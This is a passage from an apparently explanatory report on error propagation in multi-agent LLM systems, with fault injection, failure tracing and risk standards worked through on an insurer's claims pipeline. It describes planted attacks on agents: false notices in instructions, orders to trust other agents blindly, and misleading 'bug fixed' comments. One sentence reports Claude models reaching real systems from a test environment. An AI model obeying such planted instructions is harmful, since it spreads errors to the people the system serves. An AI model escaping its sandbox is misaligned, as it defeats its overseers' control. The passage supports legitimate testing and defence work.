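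These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because models learn to treat their instructions as authoritative. When the team instead put a plain false claim in a message, it rarely reached the final output in most settings, although it did in 47% of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics problems. More persuasive claims usually reached the final output, but the rate was 98% to 100% of runs with LangGraph and only 32% to 52% with CrewAI. Both frameworks connect their agents in a star, so the pattern of links alone is a poor guide to β.

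Errors also spread further when they started in the hub. In LangGraph, an error in the hub reached every agent, while one in a worker reached 9.7% of agents. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. This agrees with the calculation for the star above, and is a good reason for an organisation with a limited budget to check the hub's messages first.

The team also reports that when the error was corrected at step 2, 1.0 rounds of work contained it, compared with 3.9 when it was corrected at step 6. They interpret this as late corrections facing more resistance. But the measure counts work produced before the correction, which grows with time, so it doesn't show that agents are less willing to accept a late correction.

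### Changing β with a safeguard

The model can also help describe what a safeguard does. Xie and colleagues built software that sits between agents and splits each message into claims. It compares them with a record of confirmed claims and returns any that contradict the record. In its stricter settings, it also checks uncertain claims against outside evidence.

In LangGraph, the lightest setting reduced the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents holding the error at the end from 80% to 18%. The system was still above the threshold, because the fitted δ was now 0, but fewer agents ended up with the error because it spread slowly and the run was short. For a task that ends after a few rounds, how fast an error spreads can matter more than whether it would eventually take over.

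Across the attack tests, the lightest setting kept the error out of the final output in 89% of runs and the strictest in 94%, but the strictest used nearly three times as many tokens for each usable, error-free result. Detection alone had almost no effect. When the researchers removed the step that blocked false claims, only 3% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2% with no safeguard at all.

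### Measuring how each agent changes an error

Agents differ in how they respond to errors, and the same agent may correct one kind and pass on another. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure these responses separately and combine the measurements to predict how errors spread. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), gives useful predictions for both chains of agents and systems with loops.

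The researchers run the same question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and record what every agent receives and produces. A language model then scores the differences between the runs in factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance, each from 0 to 1. The researchers use many such pairs to estimate how upstream changes combine in each agent's input and how much of the combined change appears in its output.

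Suppose a research agent sends its notes to an analyst and a writer, and the analyst also sends a report to the writer. Testing each agent gives the following invented responses:

| Change in | Resulting change in the analyst's report | Resulting change in the writer's text |
|---|---|---|
| Research notes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Analyst's report | – | 0.6 |

These numbers form a matrix W, which holds the effects across one link. Its square, W², holds the effects across two links. The only nonzero entry in W² here is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, for the route from the notes through the analyst to the writer. No route has three links, so W³ is zero. The direct effect of 0.2 and the indirect effect of 0.3 add up to 0.5, so a change of 0.8 in the notes should produce a change of 0.4 in the writer's text.

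For any workflow, the sum is:

I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

L is the number of links in the longest route. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, each turn counts as a separate step, so the sum still has a finite number of terms. The inoperability model adds up indirect losses in a similar way. With four kinds of error, each number becomes a four-by-four table, because a factual error in an agent's input may lead it to give an irrelevant answer.

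### How well REPA predicts

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models on six workflows, including a chain, a debate and a mesh. The questions required agents to combine facts from several documents. REPA ranked the test conditions by how strongly an inserted error would change the final output. Its ranking had a correlation of about 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the inserted error alone, had an average correlation of 0.47.

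REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. An insurer could use such a ranking to choose which handoff to check first, but not to estimate annual losses.

The team also built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 1,500 questions in ten areas. The rank correlation averaged 0.81, but accuracy varied widely between areas. For questions about DNA, the correlation was 0.93 and the average error in size was 0.02. For photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82, but the error in size was 0.39.

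The effect on the answers depended heavily on how many agents received the inserted error directly. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when the error went to one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the input that the agents shared. The second case is mainly a common-cause failure. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but a shared error still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points in the multi-agent workflows. For the claims pipeline, this suggests checking the extracted record before improving the messages between the assessor and the reviewer.

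REPA can also help decide which agents should receive added information. A further test compared giving retrieved evidence to every agent with giving it only to the one REPA selected. Supplying one agent used 55% to 60% as many tokens as supplying all of them. Accuracy was 2 points lower with one Qwen model, 4 points higher with the largest, and more than 2 points lower with the third.

All three models were open and from one family, with 9 billion, 14 billion and 122 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems or to mixed teams. REPA also depends on a language model to judge the changes. The chosen judge's agreement with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.87 on factual errors but 0.60 on hallucination, where 1 is perfect. That check used a different scoring procedure from the main prediction test. In the main test, the judge also received details of the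 inserted error and was instructed not to treat them as evidence. If those details influenced its scores throughout the workflow, they could have made the agents' responses look more predictable than they were.

### A chain in which errors shrink

In both studies above, the researchers inserted the initial error. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) followed mistakes that the models made themselves. Two or three models wrote in turn about topics such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire, and each saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers. Software split the answers into separate claims and scored how well reference facts supported each one.

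Over three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, where lower is better. Between one agent and the next, 35% of the tracked claims were corrected and another 19% became less wrong. But 21% remained false and 7% got worse. The later agents also deleted 11% of the claims, so part of the improvement came from saying less. Factual accuracy fell slightly over the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769.

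Part of the fall in hallucination also came from the choice of models. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third in the main test. The Llama model may have made fewer unsupported claims regardless of its position.

Another test, covering all six possible orders, helps to separate these effects. Chains ending with the Llama model scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, so it did better when it had earlier answers to work from. The chain probably did reduce errors, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

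Jamshidi and colleagues model the process with an equation in which each agent's score is α times the previous score plus a constant that depends on the prompt. If α is a fraction below 1, the score settles at the constant divided by 1 − α. For example, with α = 0.5 and a constant of 0.1, it approaches 0.2 as the chain grows. Each additional agent then brings a smaller gain than the last, and an unclear prompt keeps producing new errors.

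### Error amplification by topology

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. The tools, prompts and computing budgets stayed the same across 260 combinations of model, task and team.

Their best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the text in the agents' logs, not the increase in wrong answers. The last column below instead compares failed tasks, using the average success rates.

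| Arrangement | Log-based amplification | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus links between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Mesh | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

The paper reports that task failures increased by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Even for independent agents, 17.2 could not be an increase in the chance of failure, because a theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that *n* independent agents can raise that chance by a factor of at most *n*, and the main experiments used no more than four agents. The log-based measure had no significant effect of its own on performance once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other factors.

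The type of task made a much larger difference than these averages suggest. In financial analysis, a coordinator could give company filings to one agent and news to another, and failures fell from 65% with a single agent to 37%. In a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the last, failures rose from 43% with a single agent to 83% with independent agents. The extra agents used up the team's fixed budget by looking up recipes and checking inventories that one agent could already see.

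Teams also tended to help less once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. The study used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models are considerably stronger. A single agent now likely exceeds that rate on more kinds of tasks, so an organisation should compare any new team with the best single agent available.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Source of the error | What the researchers counted | Result |
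|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | False notice in one agent's instructions | Agents that relied on it | Nearly all adopted it |
| Yu and colleagues | False information in one input or a shared input | Correct final answers | 2–4 points lost, or 16–27 |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Models' own mistakes | Unsupported claims | Score fell by about a third |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | Models' own mistakes | Completed tasks | Large gains or losses, depending on the task |

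The results conflict less than they appear to, because a team can make fewer mistakes on average and still pass a particular mistake to everyone. In the three-agent chains, more than half the tracked claims improved at each handoff, but over a quarter stayed false or got worse. Studies will therefore find correction when they count all the mistakes and a cascade when they follow a single mistake that goes uncorrected.

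Whether the next agent can check an error probably explains much of the remaining difference in how errors spread. Jamshidi and colleagues' models wrote about well-known subjects, so they could compare an earlier answer with what they had learned in training. Barrak's agents could go back to the original question. But an agent cannot tell from general knowledge whether a company has moved its data, especially when the agent's own instructions say it has.

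The findings about stars are also compatible. A coordinator that compares its workers' answers can stop an error from one of them, which fits both the lower amplification that Kim, Gu and colleagues measured and the 9.7% spread from a worker in LangGraph. Its position also lets it spread its own error to every worker. Adding workers gives the coordinator more answers to compare but doesn't protect the workers from a wrong instruction.

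An insurer should therefore measure β separately for each kind of error. It could insert 100 wrong amounts into extracted records and count how many the assessor uses, then insert 100 wrong calculations into the assessor's decisions and count how many the reviewer approves. Suppose the counts are 95 and 10. Giving the assessor the original form might lower the first count, and the insurer can repeat the test to check. The next section covers tools for running these tests.

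## Injecting faults and tracing failures

Fault injection means planting a fault in a system to see how far its effects spread. A tester runs the system on the same task twice, the second time with one planted fault, and compares the results. If the claims pipeline pays $150 in the first run and $750 in the second, the planted misreading got past every check. Engineers have long tested hardware and networks this way, and some companies inject faults into live services, a practice known as chaos engineering.

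The clean run is necessary because agents often fail without any planted fault. In *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026), Camel, a pair of agents that shopped on a simulated website, completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks in clean runs. *MAS-FIRE* therefore measures robustness as the share of tasks completed in the clean run that the system completes again with the fault.

One clean run per task is not quite enough to separate a fault's effect from chance. Suppose an agent has an even chance of completing each of 100 tasks. It would complete about 50 in the clean run and about 25 of those 50 in a run with a fault that does nothing, for a score of 50%. A second clean run would show the same drop. Jia and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so their scores for Camel may be too low.

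### Where the faults go in

| Place | Typical faults | Example in the claims pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Vague task; order to trust another agent | Review prompt says the assessor is always right |
| Messages | Lost, late, shortened or rewritten message | Record arrives without the date of the accident |
| Model calls | Time-out; rate limit; garbled reply | Model M answers after the deadline |
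| Tools | Wrong tool; wrong input; error | Lookup returns a namesake's policy |
| Memory | Deleted or false entries | False precedent in the archive |

Testers can delay or drop a message with ordinary software, but they usually need another language model to write a believable false statement. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compare two ways of planting such errors in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. One rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes subtle mistakes, though the agent sometimes makes none. The other alters the agent's messages directly, which lets the tester set the amount of error, for example by corrupting exactly 20% of the lines in a program.

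The tester also has to check that each fault was delivered. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, scheduled 16,200 runs with faults in messages between agents, and in 318 of them the fault never reached its target. Counting those runs would have made the systems look more robust than they were.

### What to count and how often to repeat

The final result alone doesn't show how the agents handled a fault. Jia and colleagues also count how often the agents react to a fault, how often they then repair it, and how often the task succeeds after they react. Suppose the insurer plants 100 faults and its agents react to 60, repair 45 and finish 40 of those claims correctly. Better detection could help with the 40 faults the agents missed, but not with the 15 they noticed and failed to repair. To measure spread, the tester counts how many later components used the false information.

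Because agents' outputs vary, a single pair of runs is weak evidence. If a fault causes failure about half the time, the 95% margin of error is roughly 22 percentage points with 20 runs, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. Testing different claims is more informative than repeating the same ones, since 400 runs on ten claims mostly measure how the agents handle those ten. Zhou and colleagues ran each of 100 tasks three times in every condition and calculated margins of error by resampling whole tasks.

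Small faults need especially careful comparison. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, the simulated software company. Over 30 tasks with five runs each, the runs took an average of 59 seconds longer, but the median increase was under 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. They interpret this as the delay cascading through later steps. But the delay doesn't change the text of the message, and ChatDev's agents can take a longer or shorter route on any run. Comparing clean runs with one another would show how much of the 59 seconds is ordinary variation.

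### A test plan for the claims pipeline

The insurer picks 200 past claims for which staff have determined the correct payment. It replaces the payment tool with a copy that records orders without sending money, and restores the decision archive after every run. Each claim goes through the pipeline twice without a fault and once with each of four faults, for 1,200 runs. The results below are invented.

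| Planted fault | Wrong decisions by the assessor | Stopped by the reviewer | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of two runs) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Amount in the record is wrong | 190 | 10 | 180 |
| Policy belongs to a namesake | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| Date of the accident is missing | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Archive contains a false precedent | 30 | 3 | 27 |

The reviewer stops 70% of the wrong decisions that come from a namesake's policy because it can compare the policy with the record, but it has nothing to compare a wrong amount with. When the date is missing, the assessor assumes, without flagging it, that today's policy applies. This is the easiest problem to fix, because a few lines of ordinary software could hold any record that lacks a date.

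After adding that check, the insurer would repeat the faulty and clean runs, since a check can also stop valid claims. It should choose its pass mark before seeing the results. A fifth test, in which the bank's confirmation goes missing, needs far fewer runs because ordinary software usually does the same thing each time.

### Experiments with faulty agents

Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six agent teams, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The average score fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat teams (where the agents talk as equals), and 5.5% in hierarchies (where a higher-level agent judges or directs the others' work). Scores fell most in programming, by 22.6%, and least in translation, by 4.7%.

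Errors that looked like correct work did more damage than broken syntax. A comment saying that a bug had been fixed could lead agents in all six systems to accept code that still contained it. Occasionally a planted error improved the result, because another agent demanded a correction and the agent that made it also fixed an older mistake.

The researchers also tried two safeguards. They told every agent to challenge what it received, and they added an inspector that checked and corrected messages. In one chain, a faulty agent had lowered the programming score from 76 to 43, and the two safeguards together raised it to 75.

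Jia and colleagues tested 15 kinds of fault on three teams, each running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. The table compares robustness scores for MetaGPT, a chain that writes programs, and Table-Critic, in which a judge sends wrong answers back for revision.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Order to trust another agent blindly | As low as 0% | 6% to 71% |
| Confused roles | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% |
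| Contradictory or vague task | At most 14% | 17% to 41% |
| Plan that cannot work | 44% to 56% | Above 89% |

The revision loop probably helped, but the kind of task may explain part of the gap, since MetaGPT wrote code and Table-Critic answered questions about tables. The low scores for vague tasks are also unsurprising, because when a tester replaces "sort by revenue" with "organise the data", no agent in the team has the user's original request.

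The blind-trust figures are 6% for GPT-5 and 71% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the planted instruction not to check the work, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. A model's tendency to ignore instructions isn't a reliable safeguard, because the same model might ignore an instruction to check. It is better to protect the prompts and to put essential checks in ordinary software, which doesn't take instructions from prompts.

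### Lost and damaged messages

Zhou and colleagues' experiment was much larger, with more than 29,000 runs on web, office and programming tasks. It used three workflows built in AutoGen, a framework for agent teams. One was a chain, and in another a supervisor delegated to a single worker. The third, which the researchers call "flat", was a chain with an extra branch that carried the worker's evidence straight to the final decision. It differs from Huang's flat teams.

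With faults in their messages, the chain and the supervisor's team each completed about 3% of tasks, compared with 53% for the workflow with the extra branch. The branch raised the success rate by more than 66 percentage points when evidence was lost on its way from the worker, but changed it by less than one point when the fault occurred before the worker had produced any evidence.

These percentages depend heavily on the test's design. Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the evidence handoff, and the extra branch received its copy of the evidence before the fault was injected. Some tasks with right answers also counted as failures because the required evidence had not arrived. An organisation can expect a second route to help, but not by 50 points.

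A fifth of the failures with full detection records were silent, meaning that work continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76% when part of a message was missing and 0% when the worker's evidence never arrived. An insurer that monitors its pipeline only for time-outs and missing messages would therefore miss almost all failures caused by incomplete messages.

The most harmful fault also varied with the task, so a ranking of faults from one system does not reliably predict the ranking in another. In the workflow with the extra branch, corrupted content caused 99.6% of shopping tasks and 3.1% of software-repair tasks to fail. Missing content caused 53% of the shopping tasks and all of the software-repair tasks to fail.

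In a smaller test with 106 failures, resending lost requests and suppressing duplicates rescued 72, and checking the evidence and refetching it rescued the other 34. Refetching worked only if the new copy arrived undamaged. When the same fault hit the recovery messages in the chain, none of 18 runs succeeded.

### Where the experiments agree

Huang's hierarchies did best, while Zhou's supervisor did about as badly as a chain. The results differ because Huang's higher-level agents saw several versions of an answer, whereas Zhou's supervisor saw only one message from one worker. A second source for the information that went wrong protects a system. In the claims pipeline, a supervisor above the assessor would therefore add little unless it also received the original form.

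The studies' results on communication faults also seem to conflict, but Zhou's faults removed or changed information, while those injected by Jia and colleagues removed nothing that the agents needed. Jia and colleagues repeated MetaGPT's messages, sent them in circles or delivered them to the wrong agents. MetaGPT's software filters out duplicates and irrelevant messages, and its robustness score stayed above 93%.

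Errors near the start or the top of a system tend to do more damage. In Huang's tests, programming scores fell further when the faulty agent assigned the work than when it wrote the code. In Zhou's tests, changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while changing the workflow rescued 19% to 27%. Zhou's three models were all fairly small or fast, so a frontier model might have helped more.

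### Fuzzing

In all these experiments, people chose the faults. Fuzzing instead runs a program many times with automatic variations, and coverage-guided fuzzing favours variations that reach behaviour earlier runs did not. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to multi-agent systems.

FLARE first has a language model read the system's source code and write a specification of what each agent should do, which tools it may call, the order in which agents should act, and when the work should end. The model also lists the tasks and sequences of agents that should be possible, which the fuzzer then tries to cover. FLARE runs the system repeatedly and may switch one agent to a different model, change how random its outputs are, or alter the order in which the agents start. If a variation reaches a new task or sequence, FLARE makes that kind of variation more likely.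 The user's request stays the same, because changing it would change the right answer. Finally, one model searches the logs for violations of the specification and another checks its findings.

In 16 open-source applications, FLARE reported 61 failures, of which only 5 were crashes. Three conventional fuzzers found between 2 and 6 crashes each and nothing else. In one application, a team of agents that made short videos could never finish, because the director agent had to speak twice in a row, once to make the video and once to end the job, and the software did not allow it. In another, an agent instructed to analyse property in Rome analysed property in Milan instead.

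The applications were small, with 80 to 550 lines of code, so nobody knows yet how well the method works on a large company's system. The number of failures reported also depends on which model judges the logs. Besides the crashes, FLARE reported 56 failures with GPT-4.1 and 67 with Gemini 3 Pro. More fundamentally, FLARE derives its specification from the code and prompts. If the insurer had written "fetch the policy in force today" into the lookup, FLARE would treat that as correct and miss the June renewal problem.

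### From simulation to limited release

An organisation can test a system in stages, so that early mistakes cost little and later stages are more realistic. For the claims pipeline, these might be:

1. **Simulation.** The pipeline handles past claims, with planted faults and a payment tool that sends no money.
2. **Shadow running.** The pipeline handles live claims, but people still make every decision and staff compare the two.
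3. **Limited release.** The pipeline pays claims under $500 for 5% of customers, with a daily limit on total payments.
4. **Wider release.** The insurer raises the limits in steps and goes back a step if wrong payments exceed a level it set beforehand.

Shadow running shows the real mix of forms, including ones that nobody thought to put in the simulation. But no payments depend on the pipeline's decisions during shadow running, so customers can't react to them. The decisions also aren't added to the archive as precedents. The feedback loops through customers and the archive start only with the limited release, and they may take months to cause visible trouble. It also makes sense to check that the simulation is really closed, because Claude models in the security tests described earlier reached real systems through a connection nobody had noticed.

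Even a long trial can miss rare failures. If 3,000 claims pass without a wrong payment, the true rate of wrong payments could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Two independent faults that each affect 1 claim in 100 occur together in only 1 claim in 10,000, so the insurer would need about 30,000 claims for a 95% chance of seeing both in the same claim at least once.

Planting both faults together avoids the wait, but 20 kinds of fault make 190 pairs, and testing each pair on 200 claims would take 38,000 runs. The insurer can use its dependency map to choose pairs that affect the same decision. It should also consider faults that tend to occur together. A storm could cause a rush of handwritten claims and slow the database on the same day, making the combination common when the insurer has the most to lose.

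### Following a failure back through the logs

After a failure, someone has to find out where it began. If each component keeps a separate log, matching the entries can take days. Distributed tracing links them by giving every run an identifier, which each message carries to the next component, so one search retrieves the log entries for the whole run.

Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tracing tool that uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording traces. It logs each agent's turn, message, tool call and model call as a separate, ordered entry. For each message, it records the sender, the receiver, a short preview and a digital fingerprint of the text. If the fingerprints from the sender and receiver differ, the text changed in transit. The tool can also inject faults and mark them in the log, which makes it easy to compare a faulty run with a clean one.

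A trace shows which component handled a claim, but not where a particular value came from, so each value also needs a record of its source. The record for $750 might list page 2 of the claim form, the version of model M that read it, and the prompt version. Staff could then work back from the payment to the handwriting in a few steps. They could also work forward from the misread form to every payment and archive entry that used it, which they need to do to clean up after a cascade.

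The order of events in a log doesn't prove that one caused another. The insurer can get better evidence from a replay, which restores the system to its state just before the suspect step, changes that step's output, and runs the remaining steps again. If the pipeline overpays in 19 of 20 replays with the misread $750 in the record, but in 1 of 20 with the correct $150, the misreading almost certainly caused the overpayment. Because the outcome varies between runs, one replay of each would be less convincing. The insurer also needs the archive, the policies and the models as they were on the day, and a supplier may have withdrawn the old version of a model.

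### How well models find the responsible step

Reading long logs is slow, so researchers have asked language models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test built from 184 failures in 127 agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was at first unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

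The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. GPT-4o looked for it by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method for identifying the agent responsible was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost always missed the exact step.

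Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than naming the step, because an agent usually acts more than once. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a guess can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was more accurate at naming the agent than the step.

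*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results since then. Its method first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through these links, and looks for the correction that would have saved the task. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the final count, given at step 19, was five. The correct count was six. The table was right, but the second agent had overlooked *Demon Slayer*. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error, although the error became visible only at step 19.

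| Method on Who&When | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best method for each column (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.2 reading the whole log (2026) | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA (2026) | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The 2025 and 2026 studies average their results slightly differently, but the last two rows show that a newer model alone improved accuracy at finding the exact step only slightly, while tracing the links between steps nearly tripled it. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the right one 72% of the time, which is close enough to give an engineer a shortlist to check by replay. When Deng and colleagues fed the diagnoses into a system that improves agents' written skills, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

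*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does without the written analysis. It trains a small network to identify the responsible step from a language model's internal activity as the model reads the log. This method beat the strongest rival tested by 6 and 9 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When. It requires access to the model's internals, and its training set contained about 1,500 failed runs.

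Fault injection can supply such training data with little labeling effort, because the tester already knows where the error is. *Aegis* used it to label 9,533 runs. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. On 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with planted errors, DeFA found the exact step 80% of the time, compared with 70% for simply reading the whole log. Records of how the test was made can also reveal where the errors are, so *BLADE* (2026) removed such details before testing its method.

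Single diagnoses remain unreliable, but totals can be useful even when many are wrong. In a set of failures from one agent team, all three of Zhang's methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most. An insurer with 100 failed claims could use such a count to decide which component to examine first. (REPA, from the previous section, also ranks components, but does so before anything has failed.)

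### When no single step is responsible

Suppose the extraction model misreads $150 as $750 and the reviewer misses the error despite having the original form. Correcting either step would have prevented the overpayment. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest such step, which gives a clear label but not necessarily the best repair. The reviewer's prompt might be much easier to fix than the extraction model's reading of handwriting.

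If the record has the wrong amount and the lookup also returns the wrong policy, correcting either error alone still leaves a wrong payment. Jin and colleagues identify a decisive error by changing one step and letting the system run on from there, so this failure may have no decisive error under their definition. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everything after the corrected step goes right, which would put all the blame on the first error.

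Chance also makes failures harder to trace. If correcting a step leads to success in 12 of 20 replays, the correction made failure less likely but did not guarantee success. Some failures, such as the June overpayment, come from a badly written requirement that leaves no trace in the log.

Some runs in Who&When Pro therefore have several acceptable answers. For its own investigations, the insurer could list every step where a correction would have helped and the cost of each correction. If no single correction is enough, it could then test pairs.

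### Turning test and incident records into probabilities

An injection test measures what happens after a fault. Estimating risk also requires knowing how often the fault occurs, which the test doesn't measure. In Zhou's experiment, 80% of the runs with a fault failed, but this doesn't mean that 80% of real tasks will fail, because most real messages arrive intact.

| Number needed | Possible source | Main weakness |
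|---|---|---|
| How often the extraction model misreads a claim | Random audit of live claims | Changes with the customers and the model |
| Chance that the assessor acts on a misreading | Injection test | Planted errors may differ from real ones |
| Chance that two reviewers miss the same error | The same planted errors given to both | Rare kinds of error are missing |
| Share of wrong payments that someone reports | Audit compared with the incident log | Depends on who has a reason to complain |

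The Bayesian network in an earlier section used a guessed 70% chance that the assessor decides wrongly after a wrong record, and a guessed 80% chance after a wrong policy. The test plan above gives 95% (190 of 200) for a wrong record and 60% (120 of 200) for a wrong policy. With these figures, the network predicts about 35 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims instead of 32.

The insurer should next check more live forms rather than plant more errors, because the rate of misreading is much less certain than the first figure. With 200 planted errors, the 95% range for the first figure runs from about 91% to 97%, which moves the prediction by only about one wrong decision per 1,000. If the original misreading rate of 20 in 1,000 came from a single test of 1,000 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 31 in 1,000.

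These ranges account only for chance, not for the possibility that planted errors are easier or harder to notice than real ones. To check for this, the insurer could plant real misreadings by the extraction model, found in its audits, and compare how the assessor handles real and invented errors. The insurer should also repeat part of the test whenever a supplier updates a model.

Incident records contain real failures, but only those that someone noticed. Suppose an audit of 5,000 claims finds 200 wrong payments, and staff had already logged 50 of them. The log contains about a quarter of the errors, so 30 entries the following month would suggest roughly 120 wrong payments. This estimate works only while staff log the same share of errors. If the insurer starts underpaying customers instead of overpaying them, more customers will complain and the log will grow even if the number of mistakes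 doesn't. Mandatory incident reporting, which the next section covers, could provide figures on failures too rare for one insurer to see, but companies would also need to report how many claims they handled.

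## What standards, laws and supervisors require

Many standards and laws require organisations to consider how their systems interact, but very few prescribe a method such as a fault tree or STPA. An insurer that settles claims with AI may have to show a supervisor or a court that it assessed the risks properly. It could meet a general duty to consider interactions with a paragraph saying that a reviewer agent checks every decision. If it had to analyse what happens when each link between components carries wrong content, it would find a weakness in that check, because the reviewer never sees the customer's form.

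### General standards for managing risk

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO 31000, the general standard behind the steps in the first section, is guidance for organisations of any kind. Its 2018 edition mentions cascades only briefly. It notes under the definition of "consequence" that consequences can escalate through cascading and cumulative effects, and it lists "complexity and connectivity" among the factors for an analyst to consider.

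A companion standard, IEC 31010 (2019), describes about 40 techniques, including FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks, but not STPA. It groups two of the techniques under dependencies and interactions. In causal mapping, a team draws a network of events and their causes. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how much one event would change the probability of others. The standard helps an organisation choose among the techniques but makes none compulsory, so an insurer could follow it using only a checklist and a few interviews.

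ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000 to AI and is also only guidance. It lists sources of risk typical of AI systems, such as a complex environment, a high level of automation and hardware faults.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for managing AI, and an organisation can be certified as meeting them. It must have a documented process for assessing AI risks, and repeated assessments should give consistent and comparable results. An annex lists safeguards, some of which the organisation may leave out if it gives reasons. The safeguards include keeping records of the data, tools and computing resources that each AI system uses, and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. These records would supply the list of components for a dependency map, but not the links between them. An insurer could therefore hold the certificate while relying on the first, mistaken version of its fault tree.

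### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly, such as an airbag controller detecting a crash. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report that gives guidance, but sets no requirements, on using AI in such systems. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards in full to the first class, and need additional methods for the second. For the third, nobody has yet identified adequate methods. The report also discusses using a conventional component to supervise an AI component and limit what it can do. ISO and IEC have been developing a three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.

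Older safety standards are stricter. The ISO car standard that supplied the first section's definitions of cascading and common-cause failures also requires an analysis of both. For the two most demanding of its four safety levels, it highly recommends working both backward from the harm, as in a fault tree, and forward from component faults, as in an FMEA. Engineers can choose the exact technique, but if they don't work in both directions, they have to justify what they do instead.

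### The NIST framework and a change of name

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and organisations in many countries use it. Its recommendations include keeping an inventory of AI systems, mapping the risks of every component, including third-party software and data, and planning for failures in high-risk third-party systems. Its examples of harm include damage to the financial system and other interrelated systems. A 2024 supplement on generative AI adds the risk of using third-party components that cannot be traced, and notes that when many organisations rely on the same model, they can suffer correlated failures.

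Most of this guidance is about individual components, but a cascade depends on what one component accepts from another. An organisation that listed the risks of the policy lookup and the assessor separately could follow the framework closely and still miss the June renewal problem.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The 2023 version still appears to be current. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, lists the framework under its old name, along with a concept note for a version on critical infrastructure.

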